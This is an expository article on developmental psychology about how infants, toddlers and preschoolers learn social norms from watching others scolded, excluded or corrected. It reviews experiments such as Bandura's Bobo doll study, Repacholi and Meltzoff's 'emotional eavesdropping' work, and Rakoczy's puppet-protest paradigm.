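# How children and adults learn norms from watching others be punished or corrected

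## What an observer can learn when someone else is corrected

People learn many of their group's rules by watching what happens to those who break them. A child who sees a teacher send a classmate out of the room, or a new employee who hears a colleague reprimanded for parking in the wrong bay, may learn something about what people there allow. Psychologists study this as a form of social learning, in participants from babies to adults. The main difficulty is that an observer could draw several different lessons from one correction, and an experiment has to find out which they drew.

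A traveller is visiting a temple in a country she does not know. The man ahead of her, also a stranger to the place, puts his foot on the raised wooden sill of the doorway, and an old woman sitting by the door calls out, "No! Not on that!" He takes his foot off, looks embarrassed and goes inside. The man is the actor, the person who does the act. The woman is the enforcer, who reacts against it, and the traveller is the observer, who watches and may learn. The woman's shout is a sanction, meaning any negative reaction to an act, from a frown to a fine or exclusion from the group.

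Until that moment the traveller had no opinion about door sills. She could now believe any of the following.

### Five conclusions from one scolding

- Stepping on the sill brings trouble. This is a fact about consequences, like the fact that a hot stove burns. A traveller who has learned only this will step over the sill while somebody might see her, and will stop bothering when the place is empty.
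- This woman dislikes it. The traveller then has no reason to hold back once a different person is sitting at the door. If she still holds back with a new enforcer, she has learned more than one woman's taste.
- People here dislike this man. Perhaps the sill was only a pretext. The traveller will expect more hostility towards him whatever he does next, and none towards another visitor who treads on the sill. Her own conduct at the doorway need not change at all.
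- Nobody may step on the sill here, and that includes me. She will now step over it with any enforcer and with none. She may also object when another visitor treads on it, although the act costs her nothing.
- Stepping on the sill is wrong anywhere. She will condemn it even in a temple whose own members allow it. That would be an odd thing to conclude about a door sill, and a natural one if the man had kicked a beggar.

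An observer can hold several of these beliefs at once, and the behaviour that is easiest to record is the least informative about which ones. Stepping over the sill while the old woman watches is consistent with nearly every belief on the list, while objecting when a third person fails to do so is consistent with far fewer. Disobedience doesn't prove ignorance either, since plenty of people break rules they know.

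It is hard to test in a laboratory whether people follow a norm only while watched, because participants rarely feel unobserved there. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) argues that games played for money overstate how willing people are to punish at their own expense, since the experimenter is always watching and the players may want to impress. An observer who behaves well after seeing someone scolded may likewise be trying to impress the experimenter.

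The observer also has to work out what the woman was shouting about. The man put his foot on the sill, but he also led with his left foot, kept his hat on and went in ahead of the woman, so the observer can realise that a rule exists and still be wrong about what it is. Generalisation, which means applying what one learned from a single sanction to new acts, people or places, depends on the observer's guess about which of these features mattered.

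### What counts as a norm

A norm is a shared standard of what people in some group and situation ought or ought not to do. Only the last two of the five conclusions state such a standard. The developmental psychologists Marco Schmidt and Hannes Rakoczy list four features of norms in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (2023).

A norm sets a standard of correctness, so people can compare how someone actually steps through a doorway with the right way to do it. It has normative force, meaning that it gives people a reason to act that is different from physical compulsion or obedience under threat. It is general, applying to any relevant person in equivalent circumstances. It also depends on context. For example, a handball player may use her hands, but a footballer may not. A norm can be both general and dependent on context because it binds everyone within its scope, however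 small that scope is.

If the traveller has learned only about the old woman, she has not learned a general norm. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe a family of theories in which children start with something like "actions that make Dad frown" and only later form the idea of actions that would make anyone in the group frown. Rakoczy and colleagues (2016) call the mature version agent-neutral. For example, adults think an unfair division is wrong whether it disadvantages them or a stranger.

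Normative force is harder to detect, and most disputes in this field are ultimately about it. Schmidt and Rakoczy explain it by distinguishing two kinds of expectation. A descriptive expectation is about what people will do, and someone who holds one revises it when it turns out to be wrong. A normative expectation is about what people ought to do, and someone who holds one can keep it and criticise whoever violates it. If the traveller sees a second visitor tread on the sill, the same surprise could lead her to think "so people do step on it after all" or "he shouldn't have done that".

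A related distinction applies to the standards of a whole group. A descriptive norm is what most people in the group do, and an injunctive norm is what the group approves or disapproves of. The old woman's shout bears directly on the injunctive norm. Of what most visitors do it tells the traveller very little, and it might even suggest that people tread on the sill often enough to need telling. (Strictly, a descriptive norm is not a norm in the sense defined above, and Schmidt and Rakoczy keep the bare word for standards with an "ought" in them.)

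Heyes reviews evidence that both children and adults infer that a behavior is right because it is common. In one study, children who heard that a group usually listens to one kind of music disapproved of a member who preferred another. An observer may therefore come to think people ought to act a certain way without seeing anyone punished or corrected. To show that scolding has an effect, experimenters need a comparison group that sees the same acts without the scolding.

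Some definitions of a norm require more than a standard that people enforce. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) discuss in *Young children's protest*, holds that a norm governs behaviour in a group when most members know of a rule and prefer to follow it if they believe that most others follow it and expect them to do the same. Under this definition, one scolding is weak evidence of a norm, because it shows what one person expects and the observer has to infer what most people do and expect. The definition also requires her to think about what people expect of one another, which may be too much to ask of a three-year-old. Brandl and colleagues allow that a child might have a simpler understanding of norms before then, and they doubt that any definition could settle the matter for all sides.

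The last two conclusions on the list differ in how far the standard reaches. A conventional norm holds by custom and could have been otherwise, like driving on the left. A moral norm is a rule against harm or unfairness that people think holds regardless of custom. According to *The emergence of human prosociality* (Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt, 2014), interview studies show that children make this distinction by the age of three or four. They rate moral offences as more serious and more deserving of punishment, and see their wrongness as less dependent on the setting or on what an authority permits. Researchers disagree about why. Some think that children have two separate domains of rules, and others that moral norms are simply the ones with strong feelings attached. The shout may sound the same in either case, so the traveller has to consider the act, and whether it hurt anyone, to judge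 how far the prohibition extends.

The traveller can also consider whether the act harmed the enforcer. In second-party punishment the enforcer is the victim, as the old woman would be if the man had trodden on her hand. In third-party punishment the enforcer is an unharmed bystander. A victim has an obvious personal reason to be angry, so a bystander's reaction should, other things being equal, be better evidence of a shared rule. But bystanders can have private motives too. The old woman may enjoy ordering tourists about, or may collect a fee from those she scolds. How much the traveller learns therefore depends on legitimacy, meaning whether she believes the enforcer is fair, impartial and not acting for private gain.

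### Four measures and where each falls short

Nobody can see which conclusion an observer has drawn. Researchers infer it from one of four kinds of behaviour.

#### Looking time

Researchers usually test babies by showing them a series of events and timing how long they look at each, on the assumption that babies look longer at events that go against what they expected. According to *The violation of expectation paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), this method has been used with children in the first three years of life for more than 35 years. Some researchers draw strong conclusions from the results. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers*, for example, describes them as compelling evidence that infants are sensitive to principles of fairness, in some studies from as early as four months.

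Schmidt and Rakoczy argue that looking time cannot, even in principle, distinguish a descriptive expectation from a normative one. They seem right, since a baby who has only noticed what people usually do should stare at an exception just as long as a baby who thinks the exception is wrong. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* calls the processes behind longer looking "hotly debated", because a stare may reflect surprise, a wish to explore, or a visual difference between the scenes. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* notes that babies have looked longer at inconsistent social events in some studies and at consistent ones in others, which gives experimenters some freedom in interpreting their results. It also concedes that babies who watch one character frown at another may take the frown as a sign that the second character is disliked.

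Looking time can still rule out some explanations. If a baby expects a frown when a new actor performs the same act, dislike of the first actor does not explain that expectation. It would still be unclear whether the baby thinks the frown will come or should come.

#### Imitation

From about the second year, researchers can observe whether children themselves copy the approved way of doing something or avoid the act that drew a scolding. But a child can act in line with a rule without following it, which is an old problem in philosophy. In Schmidt and Rakoczy's example, a toddler who pushes a pawn one square forward has made a legal chess move without following any rule of chess. Jensen and colleagues add that obedience does not show whether someone is committed to a norm or wants to avoid sanctions.

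A child who sees another child hand over a toy and get a hug may start giving toys away. Heyes argues that this takes only the ordinary learning from consequences that rats and birds also show. The same is presumably true of a child who sees another child scolded and then avoids the act. Avoidance alone is therefore evidence only that the child has learned that the act brings trouble.

#### Spontaneous protest

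A protest is a verbal or physical objection to an act, such as "No, it doesn't go like this". To measure protest, an experimenter lets a child see how something is done, then has someone else, often a hand puppet, do it differently, and records whether the child objects. Coders usually grade the child's response. In *How to Dax?*, a study of preschoolers, "No, not in that way" counts as imperative protest, while "That is incorrect" counts as normative protest because it appeals to a standard.

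Schmidt and Rakoczy regard this as the best evidence available, which is reasonable. The puppet's mistake doesn't harm the child, so fear of punishment or self-interest is a poor explanation for the protest, and the child is applying the rule to someone else. Silence proves little, because the child may not know the rule, may not care, or may only be shy. In *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions are modulated by their parents' moral values*, 30 of 46 children said nothing when an adult did something wrong, but 17 of those 30 looked uneasy or angry.

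Children can also protest without having learned a norm. Brandl and colleagues suggest that the child may be acting on behalf of the adult who introduced the game, helping a puppet that seems unable to get it right, or reacting to the mismatch when a puppet announces one thing and does another. Their data give some support to the mismatch explanation, since 41% of children commented when a toy figure failed to do what it had announced, and only 14% when one crossed the road at a red light. Heyes proposes an even simpler explanation, that the child finds the unfamiliar action unpleasant and wants the familiar one back.

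These objections apply to some experiments more than others. Brandl and colleagues themselves list a study of property rights that none of their three alternative explanations can account for. But when children protest after watching an adult do so, they may also be copying the protest as they might copy any other action. An experiment on learning from sanctions has to rule that out separately.

#### Interviews and ratings

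Researchers can ask older children and adults whether it is all right to step on the sill, and whether it would be all right if the priest said so, or in another country. Such questions are the only direct way to separate "forbidden here" from "wrong anywhere", and they let people give reasons. They are useless with infants. Schmidt and Rakoczy add that the questions mostly test what children know about familiar rules, and do not directly show whether a child feels bound by one. Adults, too, can accurately report that a group disapproves of something without feeling any obligation to avoid it.

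The measures also vary with age, which makes it harder to compare age groups. Researchers can only track babies' looking, while three-year-olds can protest, and older children can answer detailed questions about scope and authority. When an older group appears to understand more than a younger one, part of the difference may come from the measures used.

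## Young children who watch anger, scolding or exclusion

In 1965 the psychologist Albert Bandura showed young children a film in which an adult attacked a Bobo doll, an inflatable clown. Each child saw one of three endings. In one, described in a textbook chapter from Texas Wesleyan University, a second adult praised the attacker as a "strong champion" and handed over candy and soft drinks. In another, the second adult shouted "you big bully" and spanked the attacker with a rolled-up magazine. In the third, nothing happened to the attacker.

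Bandura then watched the children play. According to Macmillan's *The Classic Bobo Doll Experiment*, children who had seen the reward or no consequences were much more likely to imitate the attack than children who had seen the punishment. Nobody had praised the attacker in the no-consequences version either, so the lack of praise cannot explain why the children who saw the spanking copied less.

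Bandura next offered the children rewards for showing what the adult in the film had done, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The children who had watched the spanking had learned the attack as well as the others had, but had been less willing to perform it. *Albert Bandura*, from the University of Texas at El Paso, contrasts this with Miller and Dollard's 1941 theory that people learn from a model only if they copy the act and something reinforces the copying. The children in Bandura's study had learned the attack without copying it or being reinforced for doing so.

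This distinction between learning an act and choosing to perform it matters for every experiment in which researchers count how often children copy something. A child who doesn't copy a punished act may know how to do it, but no longer want to because of the punishment. Bandura's experiment doesn't show whether she holds back because she thinks hitting is wrong or because she expects to be spanked for it.

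Children's willingness to hit for a prize doesn't show that they thought hitting was acceptable, because an adult who offers a prize for a demonstration is also giving permission. A child can tell her mother which rude word her brother used without thinking it is all right to say it. But learning about consequences is enough to explain both parts of Bandura's result, without the children having learned a norm. Hitting is also an awkward choice of act for studying how children learn norms, because most parents already forbid it.

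### An angry stranger and a new toy

Earlier studies had found that by 12 months babies avoid a strange object if an adult reacts to it with fear, which psychologists call social referencing. In those studies the adult usually directed the emotion at the baby. *Emotional Eavesdropping* (Repacholi and Meltzoff, 2007) used acts that toddlers have no opinion about to test what 18-month-olds do when they see one adult get angry with another.

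1. The child sits on a parent's lap, across a table from an experimenter. The experimenter twice shows how to do something with a new toy, such as pulling a dumbbell apart with a pop or squashing a collapsible cup.
2. An unfamiliar woman, Nina, comes in and sits down with a magazine. The experimenter says "Nina, look at this" and does the act a third time.
3. Nina gets angry with the experimenter for about seven seconds ("That's aggravating! That's so annoying!"). For the comparison group, she makes remarks of the same length in a matter-of-fact voice.
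4. Nina falls silent and her face goes neutral. The experimenter puts the toy in front of the child, who has 20 seconds with it.

In terms of the temple example, the experimenter is the actor, Nina is the enforcer and the child is the observer. Each child went through the procedure with three toys and so could copy up to three acts. The researchers varied where Nina was while the child had the toy. The first experiment included 96 children and the second included 72.

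| Experiment | Nina's earlier reaction | Nina's position while the child had the toy | Acts copied (out of 3) | Seconds before touching the toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Angry | At the table | 1.69 | 4.93 |
| 1 | Neutral | At the table | 2.28 | 0.65 |
| 1 | Angry | Out of the room | 2.78 | 0.43 |
| 2 | Angry | Facing the child | 1.67 | 2.95 |
| 2 | Neutral | Facing the child | 2.33 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Angry | Back turned | 2.71 | 0.63 |

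Children copied least when Nina had been angry and could now see them. In the first experiment, they also looked at her for an average of 3.67 seconds, compared with 1.71 seconds when she had been neutral. When she had left the room or turned her back, they picked up the toy almost immediately and copied nearly everything.

The children's restraint is impressive for their age, because they plainly wanted the toys. Many smiled or reached for them during the demonstrations. Their restraint also rules out one of the five conclusions from the temple, since a child who thought Nina simply had something against the experimenter would have had no reason to hold back.

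Two simpler explanations also fail. The children don't seem to have caught Nina's bad mood, since their faces looked no more negative during the angry exchange than during the neutral one, and a bad mood should have lasted after she turned away. Nor did they copy less just because they started slowly and ran out of time. To check this in the second experiment, Repacholi and Meltzoff counted only trials in which the child had at least 15 seconds left after first touching the toy. Children still copied less often when facing a previously angry Nina (54% of these trials) than when she had been neutral (74%) or had been angry and then turned her back (85%).

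Repacholi and Meltzoff also doubt that a simple association between the act and the anger is enough to explain the results, because it should have put the children off the act even after Nina had gone. This argument is weaker than it looks for the first experiment. The children had seen the experimenter do the act twice without trouble before Nina arrived, and once in front of her, when she got angry. Animals can learn that a particular signal must be present for an act to have a certain result, and Nina could have been that signal.

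The follow-up experiments are harder to explain that way. In *Infants' Understanding of the Link Between Visual Perception and Emotion* (Repacholi, Meltzoff and Olsen, 2008), Nina stayed in the room and faced the child in every group. In one experiment, with 72 children, she held an open magazine at chest height and looked either at the magazine or towards the child's lower chest. In another, her eyes were either open or closed. Children held back after her anger only if she was now watching. They had never seen anyone squash a cup in front of Nina while her eyes were shut, so they probably already had some idea that people get angry about what they can see.

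This shows that the children understood something about one woman's gaze and anger. Repacholi and Meltzoff favour the view that the children took the act to be "prohibited" or "bad". But the children held back only when Nina was watching, which they might also do if they had concluded only that the act brings trouble or that Nina dislikes it, two of the simpler conclusions from the temple example. Their behaviour therefore gives no reason to think that they had learned a norm.

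If the children had learned, even weakly, that nobody should squash the cup, they might have remained somewhat reluctant after Nina left. The experiments were not ideal for detecting such reluctance, because no group saw a neutral exchange and then played unwatched. But the children copied an average of 2.78 acts out of 3, so they can't have been very reluctant.

Nina complains that the act is annoying, and when the experimenter says she found it interesting, Nina replies, "that's just your opinion!" An adult who understood every word would hear no rule and would conclude that Nina was irritable. The researchers chose words that toddlers were unlikely to understand, so that the children would respond to Nina's face and tone of voice.

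It is also unclear what the children thought Nina was angry about. They refused to touch the toy in only 19 of 96 trials in the first experiment and 6 of 72 in the second, which suggests that they were avoiding the act and not the toy. But they were also slower to pick the toy up, as they might be if they thought the toy itself was bad. Repacholi and Meltzoff call this an unanswered question. It matters for generalisation because a child who has learned to avoid the cup will respond differently to a new use for it than a child who has learned to avoid squashing it.

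### New toys, new situations and new people

The same laboratory then studied what 15-month-olds expect from an angry person in situations other than those that angered her. Repacholi and Meltzoff (2018) summarise the results in *The Web of Emotion Understanding in Human Infants*. In one study, babies watched the usual angry exchanges over several toys. The experimenter then did something new with a new toy while the angry woman had her back turned, so she neither saw it nor reacted. When she turned round to watch the baby, the baby was still reluctant to play.

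Repacholi and Meltzoff suggest that the babies had come to see the woman as prone to anger, somewhat as adults attribute traits to people. A stored list of forbidden acts alone would not explain the babies' response to the new toy, because a ban on squashing cups does not cover it. Repacholi and Meltzoff add that researchers would need to show that such expectations last over time and across diverse situations before calling them trait attributions in the full sense.

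Hennings (2014), in *Do Infants Generalize Other People's Emotional Dispositions Across Contexts?*, exposed 72 15-month-olds to three angry or neutral exchanges to test whether they would apply what they learned to a different situation. In a study from the same laboratory two years later, a woman whom the babies had seen get angry asked them for some toys. Repacholi and Meltzoff report that the babies handed the toys over quickly, as if to appease her before she could lose her temper with them. The babies were responding to the woman herself, since there was no forbidden act for them to avoid.

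*Will You Be Angry Too?* (Ruba, 2016), a master's thesis with 128 babies aged 15 months, reports the result that looks most like norm learning. After three exchanges with the same angry or neutral woman, half of the babies had a fourth with another woman, who had different hair and clothes and showed no emotion. Babies who had watched the anger hesitated to play in front of her, just as they did in front of the woman who had been angry.

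In the fourth round, Ruba's babies were wary in front of a woman they had never seen object to anything, so they were responding to more than one woman's taste. But the toy and the act were also new, and the babies had never seen anyone object to that act. A child who had learned that nobody may squash the cup would leave it alone in front of anyone and play happily with something else. The babies may have concluded that women who walk into the room get cross, or that playing with this experimenter's toys ends badly.

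Ruba describes the babies as expecting one person to share another's emotional disposition. She notes that this could help a baby work out quickly whether a group of people is safe, but that it could also go badly wrong, for instance if a baby with a short-tempered mother came to expect anger from every woman. To tell whether babies had learned a norm or become generally wary, an experimenter would have to test some with the same toy and a different woman, and others with the same woman and a different toy.

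Repacholi and Meltzoff speculate that controlling oneself in response to other people's emotions may be a foundation for taking on society's values later. This seems plausible, since a child who can already stop herself when a previously angry adult is watching has less left to learn than one who can't. On this view, the experiments show children in their second year adjusting their behavior to another person's facial expression, before they have taken on the values themselves.

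### When the adult addresses the child

Henderson and Woodward (2012), in *Nine-month-old infants generalize object labels, but not object preferences across individuals*, found that babies expect a new person to use the same name for an object as someone else did, but not to like the same object. By 18 months, children can also act on a taste they don't share. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* discusses an experiment in which an adult showed that she preferred broccoli to crackers. When she later asked for food, 14-month-olds gave her the crackers that they liked themselves, while 18-month-olds gave her broccoli. The older children could have done this just by realising that this woman and broccoli go together, without understanding much about differing points of view.

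A child who watches a scolding has to decide whether it reflects something everyone shares, like the meaning of a word, or one person's preference, like a taste for broccoli. Egyed, Király and Gergely (2013), in *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy*, argue that children decide based on whether the adult is addressing them. An adult who makes eye contact, smiles or greets a child signals that she has something to communicate, and researchers call these signals ostensive.

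Egyed and colleagues had 18-month-olds watch an adult look happy about one object and disgusted by another. With some children, the adult first smiled and said hello, then looked back and forth between the child and the objects. With others, she showed the same emotions without ever looking at the child. A different adult then came in and asked for one of the objects. Children were more likely to hand her the object the first adult had liked if the first adult had addressed them. The researchers conclude that children who had been greeted took the emotions as information about the objects that would hold for anyone, while the rest took them as one person's likes and dislikes.

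This would help explain the eavesdropping results. Nina never speaks to the child while angry, so on this account the child should treat the anger as Nina's own and stop worrying once Nina can't see. An older experiment with 10-month-olds, which Repacholi and Meltzoff describe, fits the same pattern. Babies were less wary of a stranger after their mother spoke warmly to them about the stranger, but hearing her greet the stranger warmly had no effect.

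Ruba is not convinced that the experiment by Egyed and colleagues shows a special role for communication. The second adult always smiled at the child and said hello, so she behaved like the first adult only in the friendly version. Children may expect people who act alike in one way to act alike in others, which would produce the same result. This is a fair objection, and varying the second adult's behavior as well would test it.

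One also cannot tell from this experiment whether children generalised the disgust, the happiness or both, because they saw the two together. Vaish, Grossmann and Woodward (2015) tried to separate them with two-year-olds and concluded that children generalise negative reactions but not positive ones. Ruba points out that their control condition casts doubt on this conclusion. When the adult who had shown disgust asked for an object for her collection of disliked things, most children pointed to the neutral object. If the children did not understand what she wanted, it is hard to say what they were generalising when a new adult asked.

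The babies in Ruba's study also expected a new woman to be angry, although the anger they had seen wasn't directed at them. This seems to contradict Egyed and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that both results could be correct. Handing over an object requires a guess about what somebody wants, while a baby loses almost nothing by pausing for a few seconds in front of a stranger, so it might hesitate on only a suspicion.

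The larger gap is that Egyed and colleagues did not study sanctions. The adult was disgusted by an object, not by anything a person had done. In ordinary life, a parent may scold an older child for drawing on the wall, then turn to the younger one and say "and that goes for you too". If Egyed and colleagues are right, much of what the younger child learns depends on the parent turning to them. Researchers could test this by running the eavesdropping experiment with an angry adult who also glances at the child.

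### What babies expect of enforcers and groups

Other researchers instead show babies a misdeed and test whether they expect anyone to react. These studies can show what ideas babies already have about who enforces norms against whom, but they cannot show that babies learn norms from sanctions.

In *Toddlers and infants expect individuals to refrain from helping an ingroup victim's aggressor*, Ting, He and Baillargeon (2019) showed 1-year-olds and 2.5-year-olds one character stealing from another while a bystander looked on. The thief later needed help with a task, and the bystander either helped or got in the way. The researchers used made-up group names or matching outfits to show which characters belonged to the same group.

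When the victim was from the bystander's group, children of both ages responded as though the bystander had broken a rule by helping the thief, whether or not the thief also belonged to that group. The effect disappeared when the victim was from another group, when the researchers had not marked any groups, or when there had been no theft.

The children expected a mild form of third-party punishment, in which the bystander withholds help. But this expectation depended on the victim's group, which should not have mattered if they thought theft deserves punishment whoever the victim is. Ting and colleagues interpret the result as an expectation that people support their own group. That expectation may be an early norm about loyalty or simply a prediction about how people behave. Either way, a child who thinks like this has a reason to see a scolding as one side defending its own, and would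 then learn little from it about what the act would mean elsewhere.

Babies also seem to expect leaders, more than others, to correct unfairness. In Illinois Public Media's *Babies Expect Leaders To Address Unfairness, New Study Finds*, Renée Baillargeon describes experiments in which two puppets each want a toy and one of them takes both. Babies look longer if a leader fails to step in, but if the other character present is not a leader, they look equally long whether or not that character steps in. If the puppet without a toy has said that it doesn't want one, babies no longer expect the leader to act. An observer with these expectations might learn more from a leader's scolding than from a stranger's, although these experiments did not test that.

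Toddlers also draw conclusions about the wrongdoer. Ting and Baillargeon (2021), in *Toddlers draw broad negative inferences from wrongdoers' moral violations*, showed two-year-olds a character who harmed someone or failed to support a member of its own group. The children were then not surprised when the same character divided things unfairly among other individuals. One bad act had lowered their general expectations of that character. A child watching a real scolding could likewise conclude that the person being scolded is bad, without understanding the rule any better.

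Long looks are also ambiguous in *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents*, which reports that babies looked longer when someone mistreated a character who had shared unfairly than when someone mistreated a fair one. The paper interprets this as a preference for a fitting outcome, in which a bad character is treated badly. In Baillargeon's experiments with leaders, however, a longer look means that the event did not fit what babies expected. A useful control showed that babies looked equally long for both characters when a neutral action replaced the mistreatment. The paper also acknowledges that babies may simply pay more attention to characters who behave badly.

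Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, avoided part of this problem by letting 8-month-olds affect what happened on a screen. When a baby looked at a character, a stone fell and crushed it. Across five experiments with a total of 120 babies, the researchers report that babies used their gaze to punish antisocial characters. If that interpretation holds up, babies act against wrongdoers well before they can speak. However, the babies had seen only the bad behavior, not anyone else punishing it, so the finding does not show what they would learn from watching punishment.

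*Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* comes closer to that question because the act is arbitrary and the reaction comes from a group. The 11-month-olds watched short cartoons in which one character knocked two balls together, a second did the same, and the first greeted the second with a happy "hey". A third character then either knocked the balls together or did something different, such as throwing them in the air. The other two either smiled and moved towards it or made an angry noise and turned away.

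If babies expect groups to welcome those who conform and reject those who don't, they should be surprised when a group rejects a conformer or welcomes a character who acted differently. The researchers predicted in advance that babies' pupils would widen at these mismatches and that babies would look at them longer. The pupils did widen (p = 0.019), but looking time did not differ reliably (p = 0.257). The pupil result comes from only about 30 babies.

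Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. The babies had just seen one act followed by a cheerful greeting, so they may have expected the greeting to follow that act again and been surprised by an angry noise, whatever they believed about groups. This doesn't explain as well why their pupils also widened when the group welcomed a character who had done something different. The researchers tried to rule out a more basic explanation by showing balls that moved by themselves, consistently or inconsistently, before the characters reacted. They found no effect on the pupils, but each condition had only one such trial and fewer babies completed these trials, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect.

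Even if the result is sound, the researchers recognise that it could reflect only a descriptive expectation about how groups treat people who differ, though they prefer to call it implicit norm understanding. The babies also saw what most characters did and predicted the sanction, whereas learning a norm from punishment would require them to infer from the angry noise what characters in this group ought to do.

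### Watching a group leave someone out

Exclusion is often a silent sanction, but babies seem to understand it early. In several experiments, Prendergast (2019), in *Infant Understanding of Different Forms of Social Exclusion*, showed 81 babies aged 7 to 9 months animations of acceptance and exclusion. The babies later chose systematically between the characters. Watching exclusion also changes how older children behave.

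Over and Carpenter found that children who had watched others leave someone out later imitated an adult more closely. de Klerk, Albiston and colleagues (2020), in *Observing third-party ostracism enhances facial mimicry in 30-month-olds*, found a similar effect on a less deliberate kind of copying, with toddlers mimicking other people's facial expressions more after watching videos of exclusion. The researchers see mimicry as one way people bond, so a child who has just seen exclusion may be trying to secure her own place.

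The review *Vicarious ostracism* supports this interpretation. It covers nine experiments, including Over and Carpenter's, in which children, adolescents or adults watched others exclude someone. Observers recognised the excluded person's distress and felt excluded themselves. Most experiments used Cyberball, a computer game in which players toss a ball to one another and can stop including one player. Observers reacted more strongly if they were more empathic, took the excluded player's perspective or were close to that player.

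Watching exclusion does not seem to teach young children that excluding people is wrong. Stengelin, Toppe and colleagues (2022), in *Priming third-party social exclusion does not elicit children's inclusion of out-group members*, assigned 186 children aged 3 to 7 in Germany, New Zealand and Northern Cyprus to arbitrary groups. Children who then watched videos of exclusion were no more inclined to include children from the other group than those who watched neutral videos. They might have been if they had learned a rule against leaving people out.

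Children also differ in how they respond to being excluded themselves. In *Five-year-olds' facial mimicry following social ostracism is modulated by attachment security* (Vacaru, van Schaik and colleagues, 2020), one player included five-year-olds in a game of Cyberball and another left them out. How much the children then mimicked these players' expressions depended on how securely attached the children were. Children who only watch exclusion may well vary too, in which case any average effect on copying would only roughly predict what a particular child will do.

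A child could do all of this without having learned a norm. In Cyberball, the players stop throwing the ball to someone who has done nothing wrong, so an observer has no broken rule to discover. A child who copies more eagerly after watching this may learn the group's norms faster, but she will copy its smiles and mannerisms just as readily. To learn which act gets people excluded, she would have to see the group exclude those who do it and keep playing with those who don't.

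## Preschoolers who watch an adult protest at a broken rule

The toddlers who watched Nina lose her temper held back only while she could see them. Slightly older children also object when somebody else does the wrong thing. An experimenter can let a child watch an adult protest at an act, have someone repeat the act later, and see whether the child protests too.

Hardecker and Tomasello (2016), in *From imitation to implementation*, studied 120 children aged two and three. Some children watched an adult enforce a norm about how to carry out an action, by correcting either the child's own mistake or somebody else's. Others saw only a demonstration of the action. The researchers then recorded whether children protested at the action the adult had objected to, and at a new action that also broke the norm.

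| | Two-year-olds | Three-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| After a demonstration alone | Rarely protested | Protested quite often |
| After enforcement, at the action the adult had objected to | Protested more | Protested more |
| After enforcement, at a new wrong action | Did not extend their protest to it | Extended their protest to it |

The obvious explanation for the two-year-olds' protests is copying, since they had seen an adult object to one particular act and objected only to that act. Hardecker and Tomasello similarly suggest that enforcement at this age arises from the chance to imitate it. A toddler who has seen her father shout at the dog for climbing on the sofa may later shout at the dog herself without believing that dogs should stay off the sofa.

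The result rules out the explanation that watching an adult protest made the children bolder by showing them that people in the room were free to complain. Bolder two-year-olds should have complained about the new wrong action as well.

On a more generous reading, a two-year-old who objects only to the act the adult protested at could have learned a narrow prohibition and be applying it correctly. In the temple, the traveller learns from the old woman's shout not to step on the sill, but not that there is only one correct way through the door. If she then scolded visitors for hopping over the sill, she would have inferred more than the shout justified. Researchers could test this reading by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the objects or the person using them. A child who has learned a prohibition should still object.

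It made no difference whether the adult had corrected the child or someone else. Egyed and colleagues, who think toddlers learn general facts mainly from adults who address them, would presumably have expected a correction aimed at the child to teach more. If the result holds up, a child who sees someone else corrected learns about as much as the one who made the mistake. But the 120 children were divided between two ages and several conditions, so the groups were small and the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

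### What children infer when nobody objects

The three-year-olds' results are harder to interpret because these children protested quite often even when they hadn't seen anyone enforce the rule. Other experiments show how much children of this age learn from a demonstration.

*The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) set the pattern for most later experiments. The wrongdoer was a hand puppet called Max. In one of the made-up games, which was a little like pool, an adult made a bat from two pieces of wood and used it to push a building block across a Styrofoam board into a gutter, calling this "daxing". The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated this as a mistake. Max later announced that he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control condition, the adult presented pushing and tipping as equally good options, and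 Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

Max therefore did the same thing in both conditions, but it was a mistake in only one. The 24 three-year-olds used normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", more often when it was a mistake. The 24 two-year-olds showed no reliable difference. When the researchers also counted orders such as "Take the stick!", children protested more at the mistake, and this effect did not differ reliably between the two ages.

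The adult had already shown that tipping the board was wrong, so this isn't quite a baseline without enforcement. A second experiment avoided this problem. Twenty-four three-year-olds built with blocks in the ordinary way, then learned a game in which one block served as a die to decide whether a player could post another block through a hole. Max ignored the game and built with the blocks. The children protested if he had said he wanted to dax too, but mostly left him alone if he had said he would rather build. Two-year-olds did the same in a simpler version of the game, though they used hardly any normative language.

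Some two-year-olds protest without first watching an adult do so. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, report corrections even from eighteen-month-olds who had learned a simple game-like action from an adult. These findings seem at odds with Hardecker and Tomasello's comparison group, where two-year-olds did not protest. The most likely explanation is that two-year-olds get more information from a named game, turns with an adult and a puppet that announces its intentions than from a demonstration alone.

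The announcement is also a problem. It was the only difference between conditions in the block-building experiment, so the mismatch explanation that Brandl and colleagues suggest fits the result.

In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) removed both the announcement and the name of the game. They showed 64 three-year-olds an adult pushing a block across the board with a suction head. For half the children, he handled the objects confidently, as if he recognised them and was using them in the usual way. For the other half, he looked puzzled and seemed to make up the action. The researchers also varied whether he used the child's name and made eye contact, or sat at a separate table, working and talking to himself. In every case, Max then said "Now I have that" and tipped the board.

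Children protested in an average of 2.47 of 4 tasks when the adult had seemed to know what he was doing, and in 1.13 when he had seemed to improvise. Whether he had addressed the child made no difference. Of the 16 children who only watched a confident stranger at the next table, 14 protested at least once, compared with 15 of the 16 who were shown the action directly. Three-year-olds apparently don't need an adult to address them before they treat an action as the right way to do something.

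The children had also copied the confident adult more faithfully, so they might have protested only because Max was doing something different from what they had just done. Schmidt and colleagues (2011) checked this by comparing tasks in which the children had copied equally well. When children had copied the action in full, they protested in 70% of tasks after the confident demonstration and 42% after the improvised one. When they had copied it only partly, they protested in 48% and 16%.

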